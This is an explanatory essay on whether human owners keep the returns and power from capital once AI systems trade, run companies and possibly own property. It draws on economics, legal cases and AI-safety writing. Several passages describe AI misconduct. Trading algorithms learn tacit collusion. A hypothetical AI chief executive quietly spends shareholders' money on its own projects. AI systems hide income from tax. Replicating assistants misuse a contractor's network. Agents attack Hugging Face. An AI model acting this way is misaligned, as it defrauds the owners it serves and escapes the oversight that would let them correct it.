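Little of this automation involves judging how a company behaves. What a company does next year is irrelevant to a program that holds its shares for a second. An index fund can't drop an individual company, so a saver who withdraws money in protest has little effect on the company she objects to. If she withdraws $1,000 and that company makes up 0.5 per cent of the fund, the fund sells $5 of that company's shares and $995 of other companies' shares.

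More capable AI has so far made a modest difference to markets. In 2024 the IMF found that most uses of AI in markets extended existing machine-learning methods, and it expected larger changes later. By June 2026, trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly, according to *Agents of change*, Breeden's (2026) speech at a central bankers' conference.

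Early tests of AI trading gave firms good reason to be careful. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two weeks, the Chinese models Qwen 3 Max and DeepSeek had made money and the other four had lost it. GPT-5 had lost more than half. But results from two weeks of trading with borrowed money depend mostly on luck. Also in 2025, Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues tested language-model strategies on two decades of share prices, and the advantages that earlier researchers had reported largely disappeared. The models were too cautious when markets rose and too bold when they fell. Both tests used models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of what the best systems could do today.

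A market can sometimes work well even when its traders have no skill. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment in which programs bid at random but could never trade at a loss. Goods went to the buyers who valued them most almost as reliably as they did with human traders. But each program was given the value of the goods to it, whereas selling shares can discipline a company only if somebody finds out that something is wrong with it.

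### When trading algorithms learn to hold back

An automated investor might discover bad news about a company and still not sell enough shares for the price to fully reflect it. Suppose two trading programs both discover that a $100 share is worth $88. They can sell borrowed shares now and buy them back for $88 once everyone else finds out. Every thousand shares they sell lowers the price by $1, and both get the final price for everything they sell. If each sells 4,000 shares, the price falls to $92 and each makes $16,000. If each sells 3,000, the price falls to $94 and each makes $18,000. By holding back, they both earn more, and the price reflects less of the bad news.

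Each program could make even more by cheating. If one sells 4,000 shares while the other sells 3,000, the first makes $20,000 and the other only $15,000. Human traders would probably need an agreement to prevent this.

Dou and colleagues tested whether programs could manage without one. In their simulated market, several speculators know what an asset is worth. Other traders place random orders, another group of investors ignores information about the asset's value, and a market maker sets the price. The speculators are programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning that keeps a running score for each action in each situation. They can't communicate, and each remembers only the previous period's price and value.

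The programs still learned to hold back, in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to information, they learned to punish cheating. If the price moved too far from its usual level, all of them traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits. When random trading was heavy or prices were more accurate, they held back without this punishment. They stopped trading aggressively because the results varied so much. After one bad loss, a program could abandon the strategy for good and never learn that it was profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call the first kind of collusion "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both gave the speculators higher profits than competition would have allowed and made prices less informative.

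The experiment is a proof of concept, and all the speculators ran the same algorithm with the same settings. More varied programs might coordinate less easily, though the researchers argue that coordination doesn't strictly require identical ones. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because nobody in the experiment agrees to anything. The distinction may matter in court, but a price that doesn't reflect bad news protects a company's managers whether or not the traders agreed to anything.

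More advanced algorithms can also learn to avoid competing. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied programs that set product prices rather than trade shares. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36 per cent of the simulations they had learned punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut the other program even once. That many periods would take 137 years if prices changed daily, but five weeks if they changed every minute.

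### When they all sell at once

The Bank of England warned in its 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms using more advanced AI might hold similar investments and react to a shock in the same way, making it worse. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangered the whole system, but the risks could grow quickly. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, said in November that trading agents could collude and amplify market swings (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). An IMF technical note raised similar concerns and added that too many firms might depend on the same few models (Digital Watch, *IMF calls for stronger AI regulation in global securities markets*).

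In May 2010, before modern AI, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Aldridge notes that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse. A fall like that does little to discipline managers, because it has nothing to do with how they run their companies and ends before they need to raise money.

A mistake shared by many investors would be more serious if it concerned whom to finance. If most funds relied on the same model, a single error could leave a well-run company without money, and its managers might never learn why.

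### What clients want besides money

An automated investor can be very good at making money but useless for anything else its client cares about. The reverse is also possible. A retired teacher might tell her AI investment agent to sell her shares in any company that drains rivers. An index fund couldn't follow this instruction, but an agent that read thousands of company reports could, and it might do so well while being a poor judge of which shares will go up.

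The sale may achieve very little, because investors who don't care about rivers will buy the shares as soon as they become slightly cheap. The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that such boycotts raise companies' cost of capital too little to change how the companies behave. They advised investors who care about such things to keep their shares and vote.

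Cheap AI agents could make boycotts stronger by helping millions of savers act together. But this would require most of the money in the market to be invested under similar instructions. Many savers never choose how their pension is invested, and American pension law generally requires workplace pension managers to put members' financial benefits first. An agent that manages such a pension by default would probably pursue only returns.

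Breeden suggested that trading agents' objectives could include public policy aims, and that authorities might need a switch to stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Both measures could prevent a crash, but they would also limit shareholders' power to discipline a company by selling, because an agent can't sell shares that it is holding for the sake of stability.

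### When the investor and the company are both AI-run

Selling shares could discipline companies better than it does today if AI systems ran both investment funds and companies and served their owners faithfully. A pension fund's AI system might detect within seconds that a carmaker had begun a wasteful project and sell its shares in the company, and the carmaker's system could cancel the project the same day.

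If the fund's system pursues only returns, however, it will keep the shares of any company that makes enough money. The savers might get richer while the carmaker drained a river that most of them wanted to protect. Neither the fund's system nor the carmaker's would have disobeyed an instruction, because nobody would have told them to protect the river.

The two systems might also be copies of the same model. The fund's system could then fail to recognize the carmaker's mistakes and keep shares that a different investor would have sold.

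Savers can still move their money to another fund, which puts pressure on any fund that depends on their fees. An AI-run fund with enough capital of its own wouldn't need their money, and neither would a carmaker that paid for its factories out of profits.

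## Whether competition forces owners to reinvest everything

A carmaker that pays for its factories out of profits can ignore investors who refuse to fund it, but its owners still expect to receive some of those profits one day. Competition might prevent them from receiving any. A company that pays dividends has less to spend on factories than a rival that pays none, and owners who never spend, like Scott Alexander's automated charity, could gradually come to own nearly everything. The reinvestment rate, the share of returns put back into growth, would then approach 100 per cent, and people could own every company without getting anything from them.

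### Critch and Christiano on saving

Questioning Andrew Critch's story about the production web, Paul Christiano argued that the pressure to invest efficiently determines how the machines behave while the economy grows, but not what their owners eventually do with the proceeds. For example, an efficient steelworks can supply steel for a hospital or for another steelworks.

Critch expected investment to crowd out everything else. He thought an organization that uses its resources only to acquire more tends to beat one that also wants, for example, people to have good relationships with their children.

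Christiano replied that keeping human values is only a very small competitive disadvantage. He relied on a 2012 argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, who imagined two civilizations that start colonizing space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could keep up by spreading at almost full speed and creating the happy lives only after they had reached the most distant galaxies within range.

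The Eudaimonians' probes would need extra instructions to eventually stop expanding and build something worthwhile. Shulman guessed that these might increase the data on board by a billionth and slow the probes by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and chance collisions with meteorites would make a bigger difference. The handicap also couldn't compound forever, because the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach.

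The economist Robin Hanson commented that this would work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

A family could similarly instruct its AI-run company to reinvest everything for forty years and then start paying dividends. The family would need something else to live on in the meantime. It would also need the power to make the company stop reinvesting, or the company might continue after the forty years are up.

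Critch agreed that supporting people would cost almost nothing in the long run, but he worried about the early years of rapid automation, when companies that pursued only power might quickly overtake the rest. A small handicap can decide a race if the winner takes the whole market. But dividends don't seem to have been a serious handicap so far, since Alphabet and Meta started paying them in 2024, during an expensive race to build AI. Critch's worry is more convincing about human supervision, since paying owners may handicap a company much less than consulting them.

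Christiano thought competition over saving was most likely to do harm through war or a race to grab resources in space that nobody securely owned. A bloc of countries that saved more could outgrow its rivals and then attack them. In that case, he said, people should be working out which treaties would prevent such wars.

### What spending costs an owner

How far spending sets an owner back depends mostly on whether it grows with her wealth. Suppose three owners each start with 100 and earn 30 per cent a year, far more than any large economy has grown for long. At the end of each year, the first spends nothing, the second spends 1, and the third spends 1 per cent of her wealth.

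| Years | Spends nothing | Spends 1 a year | Spends 1% of wealth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 1,336 | 1,247 |
| 30 | 262,000 | 253,000 | 194,000 |
| 69 | 7.3 billion | 7.0 billion | 3.6 billion |

The owner who spends 1 a year ends up with about 97 per cent of what the non-spender has and then stops falling behind. Her early spending costs her the most, because that money would have had the longest time to grow. In general, an owner who starts with wealth W, earns a return of g and spends a fixed amount c each year ends up with this fraction of a non-spender's wealth:

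1 − c/(g × W)

In this case it is 1 − 1/(0.3 × 100), or 96.7 per cent. If her investments grew by only 3 per cent a year, she would end up with 67 per cent, so a fixed bill matters less when investments grow faster.

The owner who spends 1 per cent of her wealth each year keeps falling behind. She has about 90 per cent of the non-spender's wealth after ten years and half of it after 69, whatever the growth rate. She has lost a lot of relative power, even though her spending has meanwhile risen from about 1 a year to more than 36 million.

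Keeping people alive and comfortable is closer to a fixed cost, since feeding and housing eight billion people doesn't have to cost a thousand times as much when the economy has grown a thousandfold. A rival with nobody to support would gain a limited advantage, not enough on its own to take over the economy. Owners who spend 1 per cent of their wealth every year on parks or concerts do keep losing ground, though they could limit the loss by saving first and building the parks later.

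Fixed living costs are small only for people who start with enough capital. At 30 per cent growth, someone who starts with less than about 3.3 times their yearly living costs will eventually run out of money. Many people own no shares.

The owners' cost of living also has to stay fixed. If companies bid up the price of land and energy, it might rise by 30 per cent a year too. An owner who starts with 100 and whose needs cost 1 at today's prices would then fall behind a non-spender by another 1 per cent of the non-spender's wealth every year. She would have half as much as the non-spender after 50 years and nothing after 100. The same happens to the monkeys with index funds, who go broke paying the city's rising rents. The price of necessities therefore matters at least as much as how thrifty the owners are.

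An owner can also spend money when her company pays no dividends, by selling some of her shares. Amazon paid no dividend in its first 25 years on the stock market, but its early investors could still sell shares to buy houses. Owners can't all do this at once, because whoever buys the shares has less left to spend. People as a group can consume more only if some companies make things for them instead of more machines.

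### Old owners and new wealth

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks human owners would probably become less powerful even if they started with all the capital and nobody took it by force. He compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which held most of the capital and controlled the political system. The landowners seemed well placed to make the huge investments that factories, canals and railways needed, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor or irrelevant force in society.

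Millidge thinks landowners held the wrong kind of capital. Land had been the main source of wealth for centuries, but factories earned more and were much easier to multiply. The most valuable assets in an AI economy might similarly be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet. Owners of today's assets could be slow to switch because switching is expensive and the new assets are hard to understand.

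Investors in an index fund don't have to guess which companies will succeed, but index funds mostly hold established companies, and in a period of upheaval most of the growth may come from new ones. Suppose old industries make up 90 per cent of an economy and grow by 5 per cent a year, while new industries make up the other 10 per cent and grow by 40 per cent. After ten years the old industries are 63 per cent bigger but make up only a third of the economy. An investor who owned a slice of every old company would be richer but would own a much smaller share of the economy.

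New businesses may not need outside investors either. Many early industrialists started with a small loan, bought one factory or mine, and used its profits to buy the next. Founders of successful websites later did something similar and kept large stakes. AI developers have so far needed enormous amounts of other people's money, which gives existing owners a better chance to buy in than the landowners had. That could change if AI systems can do nearly all of a future company's work cheaply.

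Millidge's other reason is that owners can't charge newcomers the full value of what the owners provide. Before industrialization, everybody knew roughly what a field would yield, so a landlord could take almost everything a tenant farmer produced beyond his own needs. A factory's earnings were much harder to predict. Suppose a riverside plot would earn £50 a year as a farm and £1,000 as the site of a mill. A landlord who knew this and had no competition could demand nearly £1,000. If he didn't know it, or if his neighbour also had land by the river, he might accept £80 and leave the mill owner with £920 to invest.

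Independent AI systems could build up their own capital in the same way if they could keep the difference. They would know more than their human investors about what a project was worth. Millidge expects people to become much richer during this process but still lose most of their power over the economy. He also thinks people could lose control long before they lose ownership, because managers already know far more than investors about what happens inside a company.

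### How big is the leak?

Millidge argues that even a 1 per cent leak to newcomers makes the original owners' share shrink geometrically. This is true, but it can take a very long time. Imagine an economy that people own entirely and that doubles in size each round. A fraction of the growth on human capital leaks to AI systems, which keep all the growth on their own capital. If the leak is ℓ, the human share after n rounds is

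(1 − ℓ/2)ⁿ

because the growth makes up half of the capital at the end of a round.

| Leak | Doublings until people own half | Years, if the economy grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 365 |
| 10% | 13.5 | 36 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 6 |

After 138 doublings, the economy would be more than 10⁴¹ times its original size. Growth would almost certainly hit physical limits long before then, while people still owned more than half of everything. With a 50 per cent leak, however, people would lose their majority in under three doublings.

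Millidge suspects that the established owners' share of new value is probably below 50 per cent today, which would put the leak near the bottom of the table. But today's newcomers are people, so human beings as a whole lose nothing to them. When a landlord undercharged a mill owner, for example, the money moved from one human to another. Only the part of the leak that ends up belonging to AI systems matters here. That part could be close to zero if AI systems can't own property, and Millidge sees little economic reason to build fully independent ones.

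The table also assumes that no wealth flows back to people. But people could tax AI-owned capital or sell things to AI systems at a profit. If 10 per cent of the growth on human-owned capital went to AI systems and 5 per cent of the growth on AI-owned capital went to people, the human share would settle at one third instead of falling towards zero.

Alignment could also shrink the leak. One reader of Millidge's essay replied that owners with well-aligned AI wouldn't be at an information disadvantage. It would be as if the aristocrats had held 60 per cent of the capital, and as if 60 per cent of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer. The aristocrats would still have had rivals, but there is no obvious reason they would have lost to them.

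### What happened to the aristocracy

British aristocrats kept their money longer than Millidge's comparison suggests. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) used probate records, which value what people leave when they die, and found that the wealth of hereditary peers began to decline only after World War I, long after factories and railways had transformed Britain. Peers' wealth also had no link with the price of farmland, so many had probably put money into other assets by then. Even in the worst decades, the typical peer in the data died a millionaire in today's money.

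When the peers did decline, other rich people did too. The richest 1 per cent held about 70 per cent of Britain's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20 per cent by the early 1980s. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40 per cent in 1920 and later reached 80 per cent. War and taxes seem to explain the peers' losses better than a gradual transfer of wealth to industrialists does.

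Some of the evidence fits Millidge better. An earlier paper from the same research, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), dates the serious decline even later, to World War II, but finds that the arrival of new peers had hidden an earlier decline. The aristocracy stayed rich partly by admitting businessmen, who were much richer than the old landed peers and kept average wealth up between the wars.

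Probate records leave out much of the wealth that families put in trusts or gave away before death. Cummins estimates in *Hidden Wealth* that English elites concealed around 20 per cent of their inheritance. Counting this hidden wealth removes at least 40 per cent of the apparent fall in the richest tenth's share of wealth over the past century, so the peers may have lost less than the records show.

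The records also begin in 1858, when the Industrial Revolution was already well under way, so they can't show how far landowners had fallen behind by then. And they measure the wealth of each peer, not the share of the economy that peers owned together. The population of England and Wales grew by about four fifths between 1851 and 1901. If a fixed group of families had only kept pace with income per person, its share of the total would have fallen by more than 40 per cent. Human owners' share could shrink much more if AI systems earned their own incomes and multiplied quickly.

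Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, think industrialists replaced landowners as the dominant economic group because of saving and work habits. In their model, parents teach children whatever will be useful to them. Craftsmen and merchants had to work hard for years before they earned much, so they taught patience. Landowners could count on their rents, so they taught their children to enjoy leisure, including music and fox hunting. These differences mattered little until industry offered high returns to people who were willing to wait. The industrialists' heirs then grew up with money and picked up the habits of the old elite.

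This theory is supported by historical examples and doesn't need any leak. It gives some support to the worry about reinvestment, since patient newcomers overtook owners who spent. It also describes a natural check on the newcomers, whose grandchildren got lazy. An AI system managing a fortune for its own purposes wouldn't necessarily have that weakness.

The aristocracy's political power declined separately from its wealth. In 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to block most laws, about a decade before peers' fortunes began to shrink in Bond and Morton's data. Many peers remained rich over the following century but had much less power, which is roughly what Millidge expects for human shareholders.

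### Can owners force a payout?

Even if a company can pay dividends and still compete, its shareholders need the board to approve the payments. Delaware law allows directors to pay dividends out of a company's surplus but generally doesn't require it. Courts will order a dividend only if the directors have acted fraudulently or grossly abused their discretion, and shareholders almost never prove this.

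In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned 58 per cent of Ford Motor Company, announced that it would stop paying the large special dividends it had paid for years. The company had more than $50 million in cash and short-term securities, and he wanted to spend heavily on expansion, including a huge new plant, while cutting the price of his cars. He talked openly about employing more people and spreading the benefits of industry. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10 per cent of the company and were building a rival car company, sued. The case, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, was decided in 1919.

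Michigan's Supreme Court ordered Ford Motor Company to pay about $19 million in dividends, on the grounds that a business exists mainly for its shareholders' profit. Henry Ford, the largest shareholder, received most of the money. But the court refused to stop the company's expansion, saying that judges aren't business experts.

Ford lost partly because he had sounded more interested in the public than in his shareholders. A board that says it is reinvesting to make shareholders richer later will usually win in court, even if the shareholders never receive the money. The directors of an AI-run company could support that claim with excellent forecasts, and a judge would have even less basis for questioning their plans than the Michigan court had for questioning Ford's.

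Shareholders who control the board can have the company pay dividends without going to court. In the Delaware case *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien* (1971), an oil company owned about 97 per cent of a subsidiary and had it pay out $108 million in dividends over seven years, $38 million more than the subsidiary earned. A minority shareholder complained that this left the subsidiary too little money to grow. The court allowed the dividends, which had gone to all the shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

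The economist Michael Jensen thought the more common danger was managers who invest too much. In a 1986 article, he defined free cash flow as the money left after a company has paid for every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital. Shareholders are better off if they get this money, but managers who want to run a bigger company often keep it. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which made huge profits after prices rose in the 1970s and spent much of the money on exploration that wasn't worth the cost.

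Jensen's remedy was debt. A company with $120 million of free cash flow a year can borrow $2 billion at 5 per cent, hand the money to shareholders immediately and owe $100 million a year in interest. Managers can cut a dividend whenever they like, but if they stop paying interest, the lenders can take the company to court. However, somebody has to make the managers borrow. He counted on takeovers for that, and a company with a controlling founder or a trillion-dollar market value has little to fear from them.

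Debt also solves a different problem from the one that worries Critch. If a company can invest every dollar at a 30 per cent return and its cost of capital is lower, it has no free cash flow by Jensen's definition, so his argument for paying out cash does not apply. Its shareholders may still want money, either to live on or because they are old. To get it, they would have to sell shares or elect directors who put their wishes ahead of faster growth.

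Governments can require payouts as well. An American real estate investment trust, a company that owns property for investors, generally has to distribute at least 90 per cent of its taxable income each year to keep its tax advantages. Many of these trusts have still grown large by borrowing and selling new shares. Their investors can spend the dividends or, if they think the next building is a good idea, put the money back in.

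## Whether the returns go to owners or to AI systems

A company can pay its shareholders only what is left after its costs, and any earnings that AI systems kept for themselves would be one of those costs. The amount AI systems keep largely determines how quickly human owners lose economic power, if they do.

Tom Davidson expects AI systems to keep little of the returns. He considers three cases in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, and in each one people end up with more income than AI systems. By "people" he means the small fraction who own capital, so he isn't predicting that everyone will be well off.

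### No wages, low wages or taxed wages

In the first case, AI systems earn nothing. A carmaker pays a developer for the use of an AI system, just as it pays for a welding robot, and whatever the system adds to profits goes to the shareholders. Wages disappear, so all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Davidson doesn't see why competition would change this. He could let his AI systems make as much money as possible without checking on them and still own the proceeds. People might grow fond of AI systems and want them to have property, but a company wouldn't need to give them any to keep up with its rivals.

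In the second case, AI systems earn wages, but cheap copying drives those wages down to the cost of computing. Suppose an AI system does bookkeeping. Each copy uses $1 of computing an hour, and customers spend a total of $10,000 an hour on bookkeeping, whatever the price.

| Copies at work | Wage per hour | Cost of computing | Left to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | $1 | $9 |
| 2,000 | $5 | $1 | $4 |
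| 5,000 | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| 10,000 | $1 | $1 | $0 |

As long as a copy earns more than it costs, somebody has a reason to start another. Growth stops at 10,000 copies, which together earn $10,000 an hour but spend all of it on computing. If electricity, repairs and replacement chips take 40 cents of each dollar, the owners of the chips keep the other 60 cents, or $6,000 an hour.

If there are only enough chips for 1,000 copies, the wage stays at $10, but the copies compete for the chips and push the rent up towards $10. The AI systems still have nothing left to save, and the chip owners earn even more. Human accountants would have to accept the same low wage. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warned that human pay could fall below what people need to live on.

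The result would be different if AI systems owned the chips. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI system legal ownership of the computing it needs and of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody could take this property away, so the system would have less reason to seize power for fear of being switched off. If the 10,000 copies in the accounting example owned their chips, they would have $6,000 an hour to spend.

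A commenter who defended the gradual disempowerment paper objected that the reasoning in Davidson's second case would also imply that monkeys are safe from people, because people would multiply until they could barely feed themselves. Davidson answered that nobody in the human economy produces things for monkeys, whereas AI-run companies would have human customers with money to spend. That is a fair reply as long as people own the chips. But 10,000 copies also need electricity and land, and their demand could raise the price of both for everyone else.

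The commenter also pointed out that some companies earn more than their costs despite fierce competition, and use the difference to grow. Suppose computing costs most AI systems $1 an hour, but one system needs 5 per cent less of it. Each copy of that system saves 5 cents an hour, or about $438 a year. A million copies would save $438 million a year, unless the developer charged that much to use the model. Davidson accepted that wages probably wouldn't fall to the cost of computing, but he thought they would come close.

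In his third case, AI systems earn much more than they need. Governments tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the revenue to people. If the systems have $100 million left after paying for computing, a 60 per cent tax leaves them with $40 million and gives people $60 million.

The same commenter thought machines would be about as hard to tax as corporations, because they could make their own consumption hard to distinguish from business costs. An AI system with $100 million could spend $80 million of it on computing for a project it cares about and call this research. The tax would then raise $12 million from the remaining $20 million. Davidson found this interesting and noted that the problem would exist even if AI systems had no wages.

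Each case makes different assumptions.

| Case | Law | Alignment | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wages | AI systems can't own property, and courts protect human owners | The systems hand over what they earn | Companies gain no advantage by sharing profits with AI systems |
| Wages equal to computing costs | AI systems may earn money, but people own the chips | The systems don't agree among themselves to limit copying | Anyone can start more copies when wages are high |
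| Higher wages, which governments tax | Governments can collect the tax and pass it on | The systems report their income honestly | Countries don't undercut each other's tax rates |

The first case requires the least government action, since governments mostly need to keep the present rules. The third requires a new tax and honest taxpayers. All three could fail if AI systems secretly spent the owners' money on themselves.

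### Can an AI system own anything?

An AI system can't own property today. Current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as legal persons (*Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, 2026). When two researchers tried offering Claude financial incentives, they had to work around this by giving the money to a charity that Claude "chose". *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that such incentives might work more reliably if Claude could hold the money itself.

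But companies can own property, and some types need very little human involvement. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how a program might run a company with no owners. Someone sets up a limited liability company, whose owners are called members and which doesn't need a board. She signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, then gives up her membership. The program now controls a company that can hold money and sign contracts. According to Fagan, Bayern also saw no practical need for a bank account to carry a name, because the bank could obey anyone or anything with the passcode.

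Courts might not accept such a company. Delaware generally dissolves a limited liability company that has no members, unless a new member joins in time. Other states have moved a little closer to Bayern's idea. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that Wyoming and Tennessee recognize decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members can make decisions through software.

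A trust could also support an AI system. A trustee holds property for somebody else's benefit or, in some American states, for a stated purpose. A donor could leave $10 million in trust to keep a particular AI system running. The trustee would have legal title to the money, and the system couldn't sue a trustee who neglected it. But if the trustee always followed the system's advice, the system would in practice control the money.

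### Companies that people own and AI systems run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company for AI systems to run, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", mainly so that someone can be held responsible for what AI systems do. In their opening story, a user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult several other companies' systems, and one of all these systems uses a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, nobody can work out which system did it.

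An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and go to court. Its owners would have to be people and disclose their names. They would give an AI manager a digital key, and anything the manager did with the key would legally bind the company. The manager could issue weaker keys to other AI systems, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. In most cases the owners could lose only what they had invested. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI systems to act through A-corps when they deal with the public on their own.

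The owner of an A-corp would hold its shares, but an AI manager with the full key could spend the company's money as it liked. According to the proposal, the manager would spend carefully because it needs money and computing for its own goals. This need would protect the company from waste, but it would also give the manager a reason to keep cash in the company instead of paying dividends, much as the oil executives did in Michael Jensen's account.

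Owners who disagreed with the manager's goals might take all the money as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might instead pay a successful manager a salary by letting it spend some of the company's money on its own goals. Suppose an A-corp makes $1 million a year, and its manager would raise this to $1.2 million if it could spend 5 per cent of the profit on animal welfare. The manager would spend $60,000, and the human owners, who would still legally own everything, would receive $1.14 million, up from $1 million.

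These salaries could answer Davidson's question about why competition would lead AI systems to acquire wealth. If paying AI systems raised profits, companies that paid them would outgrow companies that didn't. But a well-aligned system would already be doing its best for the owners, so paying it would achieve nothing. Competition would therefore push owners hardest to share profits with poorly aligned systems, the ones they would least want to make rich. Davidson would want a human to be the ultimate owner of any company made up only of AI systems, unless there was strong evidence that the systems were deeply aligned.

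### Programs that nobody owns

Some programs might lose their human owners by accident. Fagan describes an automated newsletter that could keep collecting payments after all records of its ownership had vanished. Fagan thinks it can get a new owner under old rules of property law.

If a court can trace a program to its creator, the creator owns it under the rule of accession, which also gives a cow's owner the calf. If nobody can trace the program but it runs on a server that only one person uses, that person gets it. If it runs in a large cloud company's data centre, it generally goes to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody of it. If an ownerless program is worth $5,000 but would cost $20,000 to capture, nobody would try, so a government or charity could offer a reward of more than $15,000.

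Fagan is mostly concerned about tax. An ownerless program that files people's tax returns might pay no tax itself and could undercut an identical service with a known owner. Owners would then have a reason to make their programs untraceable and collect the profits through anonymous payments. The economist Tyler Cowen described a related problem in 2023, in which AI agents create new agents that nobody asked for. Cowen suggested that nobody owns these new agents, but Fagan wants them to have a legal owner.

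Under Fagan's rules, an AI system would always be somebody's property and never an owner itself. The rules reward the first person to take possession of a system, which would work well for one that runs a forgotten newsletter. But a highly capable system might protect its passwords so well that no bounty hunter could take possession of it, and the reward would then have no effect.

### Spending money without owning it

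Human managers enjoy company jets that belong to the shareholders, and an AI system could similarly benefit from property it doesn't own. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* warns that the distinction between managing someone else's property and having your own can quickly disappear in practice.

Suppose a company takes in $100 million a year and could run on $60 million. Its AI chief executive spends $80 million, including $20 million on computing for its own projects. The shareholders' profit is $20 million instead of $40 million, although they still own every share. They may not notice the loss, because $20 million looks like a healthy profit.

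A misaligned AI system could be harder to deter from misusing company money than a manager who spends it on jets. As Ma and Shleifer pointed out, such a manager may get little enjoyment from each dollar he wastes. But an AI system that wants to prove theorems gets a full dollar's worth of theorem-proving from each dollar it spends on computing. To the system this is as good as taking the money, so a 5 per cent salary wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

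Competition limits the damage, because a company that wastes a fifth of its income will struggle against one that doesn't. It protects owners much less if every company's AI system wastes money in the same way. In one of Davidson's scenarios, anyone who wanted to compete would have to use AI systems that put more than 99 per cent of their output towards the systems' own goals. He thought changes on that scale were unlikely.

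In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, showing that AI systems can use a company's computers for something the company never wanted. But the attack lasted three days, and it isn't evidence that AI systems would build up wealth at their owners' expense year after year.

### Which people get the money now

For now, the returns from AI legally go to people and the organizations they control. They might go to the shareholders of chip makers, AI developers or the companies that use AI, or to customers through lower prices.

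Chip makers have made large profits. Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its net profit was $65.3 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026), or 56 cents for every dollar of revenue. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter through dividends and share buybacks (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, was still losing money.

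Nvidia's share of the money could shrink. Nvidia reported that its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 75 per cent in the previous quarter and 74.8 per cent in the latest one. It expects a margin of 71 to 72 per cent next quarter, which would leave more for its suppliers or customers.

Companies that use AI have gained less from it so far. Only 37 per cent of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said AI had any effect on their organization's earnings, the same share as a year earlier, according to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* (2026). Yet McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that eight in ten said AI had improved their own productivity.

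Employees might save time without their employer earning more, or the cost of the AI might use up the savings. The savings might also go to customers. If AI cuts the cost of making a car by $1,000 at every carmaker and they compete hard, the price falls by $1,000. The carmakers then make no more profit than before, and the savings go to car buyers, whether or not they own shares.

The survey can't show which explanation is right. It collected 1,719 responses online in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and relied on what respondents said about their organizations. The 37 per cent is also a share of respondents, not of dollars, so the gains could have doubled at the same companies without changing the figure.

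Nvidia's revenue doesn't directly measure the returns from AI either, because it is what other companies spend on chips. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of it, and they are buying chips largely in the hope of future profits. If those profits never arrive, much of Nvidia's income will have been a transfer from the cloud companies' shareholders to its own.

These figures are weak evidence of who would collect the returns in a fully automated economy, or how much AI systems might keep, because people still do most of the work today and their wages pay for much of what companies sell. Nvidia's profits do support one part of Davidson's second case, that suppliers of computing can charge a lot while it is scarce. But if robots learned to build chip factories cheaply, the owners of energy, land or minerals might collect the money instead. Arbel and colleagues think there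 is a good chance that the few companies that develop and own AI will receive most of the returns, though they call this a hard economic question.

Someone who owns shares only in a carmaker might gain nothing as a shareholder from its automation, even if every AI system in the company obeys her.

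## Whether human property rights would still be enforced

Shareholders get a company's profits only if somebody can make the company pay them. Today the courts do that, backed by the police. Anyone who plans to live off her shares in an AI-run economy is counting on the courts and police to keep protecting her claim after nobody needs her as a worker or a soldier.

### An entry in a register

In practice, a share is an entry in a register. An American who buys shares through a broker usually doesn't appear in the company's register, which lists Cede & Co., a nominee for the country's central depository. The depository's records show how many shares each broker holds, and the broker's records show how many of those belong to the investor.

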